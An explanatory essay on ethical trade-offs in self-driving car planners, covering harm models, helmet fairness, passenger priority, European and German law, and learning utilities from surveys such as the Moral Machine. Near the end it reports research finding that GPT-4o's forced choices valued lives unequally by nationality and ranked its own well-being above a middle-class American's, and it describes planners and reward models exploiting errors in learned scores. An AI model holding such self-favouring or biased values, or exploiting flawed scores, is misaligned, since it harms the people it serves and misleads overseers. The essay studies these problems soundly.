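A camera can usually tell a pedestrian from a cyclist and a lorry from a small car, but it can't reliably tell how old someone in a winter coat is or whether the people in an oncoming car are wearing seat belts. It may not be able to count them either. A planner could assume the US average of 1.52 people per car, but this would be badly wrong for a full minibus or an empty robotaxi. If an empty robotaxi is behind the car in the cyclist example, only one person is delayed, and the car should wait.

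Designers can use averages for what the sensors miss, and over many journeys some of the errors will cancel out, but not those that always affect the same group. If the harm model underestimates how fragile older cyclists are, every car in the fleet will pass them a little too closely.

### The helmet problem

Better information can make the car's choices less fair. The philosopher Patrick Lin and the transport researcher Noah Goodall both discuss a car that can't avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If the expected harm is 0.4 with the helmet and 0.6 without, a planner that minimises total harm will hit the rider with the helmet. In a similar example from Lin, a car that must hit either a sturdy SUV or a small hatchback will choose the SUV, whose owner may have paid extra for safety.

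Riders seem unlikely to stop wearing helmets to avoid becoming targets, which is another worry critics raise. According to the US road safety agency, a helmet lowers a rider's risk of dying in a crash by about 37%. Cars would have to make crashes nearly 60% more frequent for riders with helmets before riding without one became safer, and a forced choice between two motorcyclists is extremely rare.

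The unfairness is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require a dilemma. A planner that predicts less harm to cyclists with helmets will leave them slightly less room every time it overtakes. Human drivers may already do this. The psychologist Ian Walker cycled with a distance sensor and reported in 2007 that drivers passed about 8.5 cm closer when he wore a helmet. Others later reanalysed his data and disputed that helmets affected dangerously close passes.

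A designer could have the harm model ignore helmets and give both riders the same score. The car would then choose between them at random or on other grounds. The average harm would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, but the car would no longer penalise people for protecting themselves. Extending the Munich planner's responsibility discount to riders who break a helmet law would be worse. With a responsibility share of 0.5, the bareheaded rider's harm would count as only 0.3, so the car would hit him, and he would suffer a serious injury for an offence that normally brings a fine.

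### How other people react

None of the costs so far include what other drivers do in response. A driver stuck behind a slow robotaxi may lose patience and overtake both it and the cyclist. Suppose one driver in 1,000 does this, and each attempt has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing someone. That adds

1/1,000 × 1/100,000 × $13,000,000 = $0.13

to the cost of waiting. Even if only the passenger's delay counts, waiting now costs $0.28, and the car should pass wide. The two probabilities are invented, but a designer who leaves them out has in effect set them to zero.

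Some reactions develop only as people learn how the cars behave. Drivers may push in front of cars that always give way. If robotaxis become too slow, some passengers will go back to driving themselves, perhaps less safely. A planner that scores one trajectory at a time can't detect these effects, because no single manoeuvre causes them. The company would have to estimate them for the whole fleet and adjust the weights.

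### May passengers count for more?

A taxi driver has a special duty to look after her passengers, and one might expect the same of a robotaxi. Carmakers also have a commercial reason to favor passengers, since people may refuse to buy a car that would sacrifice them. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager, Christoph von Hugo, said that the company's self-driving cars would save the people inside, because the car could be more certain of saving them than of saving anyone outside. The company later denied that it had made such a decision. If the car is more likely to save its passengers, expected utility already takes this into account, so von Hugo's reason doesn't require giving them any priority.

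On the other hand, passengers benefit from the journey and have a metal shell and airbags to protect them. The cyclist has neither advantage and didn't agree to the risk.

Evans and colleagues (2020) propose a compromise called Ethical Valence Theory in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. In this theory, everyone on the road, including the car's passengers, has a claim on how the car behaves. The strength of a claim depends on how badly the person might be hurt and on their "valence", the priority society gives to people in their position. The designer chooses a moral profile that determines how the car settles conflicting claims. Under one profile, the car protects the road user with the highest valence unless this would put its own passengers in serious danger. Under a more self-protective profile, the car puts its passengers first until the danger to someone else becomes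 too great.

This makes the priority visible, so regulators and customers can argue about it. But someone still has to choose the valences and the thresholds. Evans and colleagues want them to reflect what the public finds acceptable, which may differ from what is right.

The simplest way to favour passengers in a cost function is to multiply their risk by a weight above 1. Even a weight slightly above 1 can change which plan the car chooses. In the cyclist example with two people delayed, passing wide costs $0.156 for the risk to the cyclist and the oncoming driver, plus $0.091 for the risk to the passenger. Passing closely costs $0.260, all for the risk to the cyclist. If the passenger's risk counts 15% more than other people's, passing wide costs slightly over $0.260, so the car passes closely instead.

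### What the law allows

Germany has the most detailed rules on weighing people against each other. In 2017 a government ethics commission published 20 rules for automated driving. When an accident is unavoidable, the ninth rule prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but the commission thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who have no part in it, so a car may not swerve into people on the pavement to save its passengers.

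The ban on offsetting reflects German constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. It held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat them as mere objects. A utilitarian would instead have compared how many people would die in each case. The commission was less sure, and its members didn't fully agree, about cases in which several people are already in danger and the car can only affect how many are saved.

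Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving turned part of this into law. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car can't avoid harming one protected interest or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person's life or another's, it may not weight the lives by personal characteristics. The act doesn't settle whether five lives count for more than one.

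These rules allow a single value for every death but not a value based on remaining life years. It is less clear whether they allow harm estimates that depend on age. A planner that steers towards a younger pedestrian because she is more likely to survive seems to make exactly the distinction that the commission wanted to ban, even though it assigns both lives the same value. A helmet isn't obviously a personal characteristic, so the act might not protect a motorcyclist who wears one.

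The European Union adopted a similar ban on weighting by personal characteristics in its 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Those rules also forbid the car to put the lives of people inside it above the lives of people outside. In an emergency, this seems to rule out even the extra 15% for passengers, but it doesn't prevent a designer from giving more weight to people outside. In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that automated vehicles help reduce the unequal dangers road users face, which could justify giving a cyclist extra room.

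These provisions deal mainly with imminent crashes and give little guidance on choices between a tiny risk and a short delay, which make up most of a planner's trade-offs. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead sets a general standard by requiring the government to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A careful driver sometimes overtakes a cyclist, but the act doesn't specify how much risk she may take to save 20 seconds.

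The United States regulates these choices even less. In 2016 the federal road safety agency asked developers to explain how their vehicles handle ethical conflicts, but it dropped the request from its guidance a year later. So American developers largely choose their own weights for passengers, cyclists and delay, subject to state traffic laws and the threat of lawsuits.

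## Can the utilities be learned from people's judgements?

A developer who is free to choose the weights for passengers, cyclists and delay could base them on the public's judgements. Most people can say which of two outcomes they think is better, even though few could say how many points to deduct for a broken leg. With enough of these comparisons, the developer can use a statistical model to find a set of utilities that would explain them.

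### From choices to scores

The usual tool is a random-utility model. It assumes that each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) for a person, and that her impression of it varies randomly around that average. She picks whichever outcome seems better at the moment of choosing. If the variation follows a bell curve and is equally large for every outcome, we can choose the unit so that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ(μ(x) - μ(y))

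Φ turns a gap in utility into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%.

Suppose a robotaxi often asks a regular passenger how it should have dealt with a cyclist. She prefers waiting to passing wide 69% of the time, and passing wide to passing closely 84% of the time. The corresponding gaps in score are 0.5 and 1. If we set the score for passing closely at 0, passing wide scores 1 and waiting scores 1.5. The model predicts that she will prefer waiting to passing closely 93% of the time, since Φ(1.5) is 0.93. If the real figure is 75%, these scores don't describe her choices well.

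Scores learned from a person's choices measure how reliably she picks one outcome over another, which can differ from how much better she thinks it is. Nearly everybody would take £101 over £100, just as they would take £1,000 over £100, so the scores end up far apart in both cases. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, make this objection to a proposal for prioritising kidney patients. If people choose a young patient over an old one with probability 0.9, it doesn't follow that treating the young one is nine times as valuable.

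The unit is also a problem when a designer combines several people's scores. Someone who always gives the same answer gets larger gaps between scores than someone whose answers vary, even if both care equally about the result. Adding their scores is therefore an interpersonal comparison that gives more weight to people who answer consistently.

### Cars for other people

Learned scores also depend on the question people are asked. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys, each of 182 to 451 Americans. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in another survey only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one.

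The respondents were much less keen to own such a car. Two of the surveys asked how likely they would be to buy one, on a scale up to 100:

| Survey | Car | Median likelihood of buying |
|---|---|---|
| 259 people, imagining a relative on board | Protects its passengers | 50 |
| | Minimises casualties | 19 |
| 393 people | Not regulated | 59 |
| | Required by law to minimise casualties | 21 |

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People think everyone would be better off if all cars minimised casualties, but each person has a reason to ride in one that protects its passengers. Governments often solve such problems by regulation, but most respondents opposed it here, and it might lead to more deaths by putting buyers off. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a rule requiring them to minimise casualties would prevent another ten. If the rule delayed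 the cars by one year, it would take a century to prevent as many deaths as the delay had caused.

The participants were asked about hypothetical purchases in 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car, and the researchers warned that attitudes might change. Robotaxis also weaken the argument about buyers, since the passengers don't choose the software. But a designer who wants to learn a utility function still has to decide whether to ask people as citizens or as customers, because the same person may give utilitarian weights as a citizen and weights that favour the car's passengers as a customer.

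In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) found a similar effect when they asked people to imagine themselves as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Participants tended to protect themselves, even when the other option would clearly have saved more lives, though they became more utilitarian as more lives were at stake. Someone who wants impartial weights would naturally use the observers' answers, but choosing them is itself a moral decision.

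### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016. It shows visitors a self-driving car that can't avoid killing one of two groups, and they click on the outcome they prefer. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Each group had up to five characters, including children, doctors, homeless people, criminals and pets. The dilemmas varied nine factors at once, such as the characters' ages, the size of each group and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers estimated how much each factor changed the probability of being spared, averaged over the other factors. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more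 likely to be spared than elderly ones, or roughly 75% against 25%.

Preferences varied between countries. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a group of mostly Latin American ones. People in countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare characters of high social status. A car that learned its weights from local answers would therefore protect the poor least in the most unequal countries.

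Awad and colleagues say policymakers shouldn't treat the results as the final word, partly because visitors selected themselves. The scenarios also leave out uncertainty, though handling it is most of a real planner's work. Visitors knew exactly who everyone was and who would die, so their answers don't show how much extra risk to a cyclist they would accept to spare a passenger a short delay.

Some survey answers are hard to defend under any common moral theory. The transport researcher Noah Goodall told Scientific American, in *Survey Polls the World*, that people had suggested unethical actions such as saving dogs rather than criminals. The preference for saving the young also conflicts with the German rules against distinguishing between people by personal features.

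### When people may choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine never let visitors answer that both groups should count equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered, using samples of 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in Britain. Half had to choose which group a car should save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. For example, 87.7% chose to save women over men. The other half could also choose to treat the two groups equally, and 97.9% chose equal treatment for men and women.

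In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues from the Moral Machine team pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't, which made equal treatment sound more attractive. With another 843 people, Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Equal treatment still won on most questions, with 92.6% support for ignoring gender, but its support fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

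The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors, who had used sliders to show how much each factor should matter. Setting a slider to the middle meant treating both sides equally. Most visitors still favoured young people, larger groups and people crossing legally. But they wanted people of high and low status to count equally, although their choices in the dilemmas had favoured high status. A utility function learned from those choices would contain a bias that the same people rejected when asked about it directly.

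The principle of treating people equally also doesn't specify what a car should do, so Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced it with specific rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two groups. Their 102 participants chose the impartial rule 68% of the time overall. Staying on course was the most popular version, at 76%. Participants in another survey, described in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, similarly wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake by default, whether or not this produced the most well-being.

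The change of wording made a large difference for age:

| Impartial option offered | Share choosing it for young and old |
|---|---|
| "Treat equally" (Bigman and Gray) | 77.3% |
| Ignore personal features when deciding whom to kill (Bigman and Gray) | 61.1% |
| A specific rule, such as staying on course (Paulo and colleagues) | 41.2% |

The samples differed too, so wording may not explain the whole drop. A designer who used the first survey would leave age out of the utility function, while one who used the last would probably include it. The surveys agree much more on gender, since about 90% of the answers in the last survey were impartial.

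### Letting learned models vote

Noothigattu and colleagues turned the Moral Machine's data into a working decision system. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Awad, who worked on both projects, had described the original experiment as purely descriptive. The new system used about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people and worked in four steps:

1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes.
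2. Learn a set of weights for each voter. The weights cover 23 features, such as the number of girls or elderly men in a group, and an outcome's score is their weighted sum.
3. Average the weights of all the voters.
4. In an emergency, score the available outcomes with the average weights and choose the highest.

The system decides only when the car has no way of avoiding the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it. Averaging in advance saves time, because a car about to crash can't consult 1.3 million separate models. But the average can disagree with a vote. In this invented case, three voters compare outcomes X and Y:

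| Voter | Score of X minus score of Y | Probability of choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.8 | 0.79 |
| Jack | 0.8 | 0.79 |
| Kim | -2 | 0.02 |
| Average | -0.13 | 0.53 |

Y has the higher average score, but X would win slightly more votes on average. Kim's consistency gives her enough weight to overrule the other two.

Such conflicts seem to be rare in practice. In 3,000 tests, the averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. But these tests compare the averaged model with the individual models, not with the voters' own judgements. Each voter had made only about 14 comparisons on average, too few to determine 23 weights. In a simulation with ten features and voters whose true weights were known, the learned models led to the right choice 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and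 92.4% after 100.

Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many voters. Random mistakes should cancel out, but a bias that most voters share will remain no matter how many people vote. The researchers also describe a related project to distribute donated food in Pittsburgh, in which a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff took part. Many of them answered as many as 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. This looks like a better use of the method, because the voters knew the problem well and were affected by the results.

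The researchers also prove that their system doesn't depend on a controversial choice of voting rule. The highest-scoring outcome is always among the winners under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. The proof applies to the averaged model, which in effect replaces the population with a single voter whose answers vary at random, so it doesn't get around Arrow's theorem. If the real voters belong to opposing camps, the averaging removes their disagreement before the voting rule applies.

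### The utilities of language models

Researchers can ask language models the same kind of question. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose the state they preferred from a pair, answering only "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders, so that a model that answered "A" regardless of the order would be scored as indifferent. The researchers then fitted a random-utility model to the answers, allowing the utilities of some outcomes to vary more than those of others.

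Larger models gave more consistent answers. The largest preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples, and a single utility scale predicted their choices better than those of small models. Their utilities for gambles were closer to the average utility of the possible results, which expected utility theory requires them to equal. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the utilities reflect more than a habit of answering "A" or "B", though they fail to predict many of the answers.

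To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people, N, and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Suppose a is 1 for everyone, while b is 0 for Americans and 2.3 for Japanese people. One Japanese life then scores 2.3, about the same as ten American lives, since ln(10) is about 2.3. The exchange rate is therefore ten American lives to one Japanese life, which is roughly what the researchers found for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In GPT-4o's choices, American lives also ranked below Chinese ones, Chinese lives below Pakistani ones, and the well-being of a middle-class American below GPT-4o's own.

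An exchange rate of ten to one can reflect either a strong or a weak preference. In this example, it means that the model picks one Japanese life over one American life as reliably as it picks ten American lives over one. If it does both 95% of the time, the bias is strong. If it does both only 55% of the time, the exchange rate is still ten to one, but neither nationality nor the number of lives has much effect on the model's choices.

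The curve also differs from the utilitarian sum, in which every life adds the same amount. On the curve, going from one life to ten adds as much as going from ten to 100. An agent that maximised the curve's expected value would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and an even chance of saving one or 100, although the gamble saves 50.5 people on average.

Bigman and Gray's objection to the Moral Machine applies here too, because the models had no option to answer that all lives count equally. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly, but they take its pattern of choices to reveal its real values. The slider data suggest instead that direct answers and forced choices may measure different things, as they did for people's attitudes to social status. To find out which matters more for safety, researchers would have to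 watch how a model allocates real help. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and its successors may have different exchange rates.

Mazeika and colleagues propose retraining models to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected people who deliberate on an issue. They simulated an assembly using profiles based on US census data and trained a model on the simulated preferences. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations that weren't in its training data. Developers can therefore change a model's utilities, but the experiment doesn't establish that the assembly's preferences are the right ones.

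### From what people prefer to what a machine ought to do

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that a survey of what people value can't by itself show what is right, because a moral conclusion doesn't follow from facts alone. For example, if few people are honest, it doesn't follow that dishonesty is right. Philosophers call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy.

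A designer could fill the gap with a moral premise, such as "machines ought to follow the preferences we observe in people". Kim and colleagues reject this premise because people often cheat, and whole societies have accepted slavery. They also doubt that designers can avoid the problem by filtering the data. The Moral Machine had no questions about race, which kept racial prejudice out of the results. But excluding race while including age, fitness and status was an ethical choice, and the researchers needed a moral reason for it.

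The mistake is easier to make because "utility" has two meanings, which Broome distinguishes. A learned utility function represents what people choose, and they may choose out of prejudice.

A better defence of voting is that when people disagree about ethics, a fair vote is a legitimate way to decide, whether or not the majority is right. Noothigattu and colleagues come close to this when they argue that society needs an approximation of the true ethical principles because ethicists haven't agreed on them. The argument has some force for choices that a community has to make together, such as how much delay to accept for safer roads, but it is weaker when the majority votes on whether a minority's lives should count for less. Democracies usually protect some rights from majority votes for this reason.

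Kim and colleagues would instead begin with principles that don't come from surveys, and use observation to find out whether an action satisfies them. They give three principles: other people must be able to act on the same reasons without defeating the purpose, the action must maximise expected utility among the permitted options, and it must respect other people's autonomy. Observation plays a different part in each of their traffic examples:

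| Case | What the principle asks | What observation adds |
|---|---|---|
| An ambulance uses its siren on every trip | Would sirens still work if all ambulances did this? | Drivers would probably start to ignore them |
| A car joins a busy road without waiting for a gap | Does this produce the most utility? | It is dangerous where drivers don't expect it, but can be acceptable where they do |
| A pedestrian runs out while another car follows closely | Does braking or not braking violate someone's autonomy? | Very little, because the physics decides |

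In the second case, local opinion matters because it affects how likely a crash is. It doesn't make the manoeuvre right by majority vote.

This separation helps, but the principles still need a defence. Kim and colleagues derive them from the idea that a good reason for one person must be a good reason for anyone in the same position, and many philosophers would dispute the derivation. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes proposals to combine the public's moral intuitions with expert judgement. But experts disagree too, and Kim and colleagues cite evidence that professional ethicists' intuitions are much like everyone else's.

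Given this separation, a utilitarian designer can use surveys to help estimate how bad things are for the people who experience them, such as how much a close pass frightens a cyclist or how much pain a broken leg causes. The principle that everyone's pain counts equally doesn't have to come from a survey. Most of the Moral Machine's questions were instead about whose lives should count for more.

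### When the planner finds the errors

Even if a designer asks people the right question, the learned function will have some errors. A planner makes these errors more serious because it looks for the highest score, and a plan can score highly either because it is good or because of an error. Suppose every plan is worth 0, and the function's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner compares ten plans, the highest score will be about 1.5 on average. If it compares 1,000, the highest score will be about 3.2, though the chosen plan is still worth 0.

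The result is worse if the function overrates harmful plans. Suppose cyclists compared passing distances between 1 and 2 metres and preferred the wider ones. A simple function fitted to their answers might give one point per metre and so score a 3-metre gap above a 2-metre one, even though a 3-metre gap on this road puts the car in the path of oncoming traffic.

| Passing distance | Learned score | True value |
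|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 metres | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 metres | 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 metres | 3 | -50 |

A planner that considers only the first three distances chooses 2 metres, the best of them. A more thorough planner also considers 3 metres and chooses it, causing a head-on crash. The Moral Machine's visitors compared two outcomes at a time, but a car's planner may compare hundreds of trajectories several times a second, so it has far more opportunities to encounter such errors.

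In 2022, Leo Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect with language models. They used one large model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to predict its scores. They then searched for answers that a smaller model rated highly. As they searched harder, the smaller model's scores kept rising, while the large model's scores for the same answers rose at first and then fell.

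The driving agent in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) may be a more recent example. It learned needless self-sacrifice from human ratings. But the raters may really have preferred self-sacrifice. If so, the agent learned their preferences correctly, and the ratings were a poor guide to the researchers' utilitarian rule. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but more training on the same ratings wouldn't have helped either way.

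Designers can limit the damage by keeping the planner close to the kinds of plan that people have actually judged. In the cyclist example, the planner would pass at no more than 2 metres until someone has asked people about wider gaps. It may then miss a good plan that nobody thought to ask about. Designers can also subtract points from plans whose scores are uncertain, but this works only if the uncertainty estimates are reliable. A straight-line model fitted to thousands of consistent answers about distances between 1 and 2 metres would give a very low uncertainty estimate for 3 metres as well.
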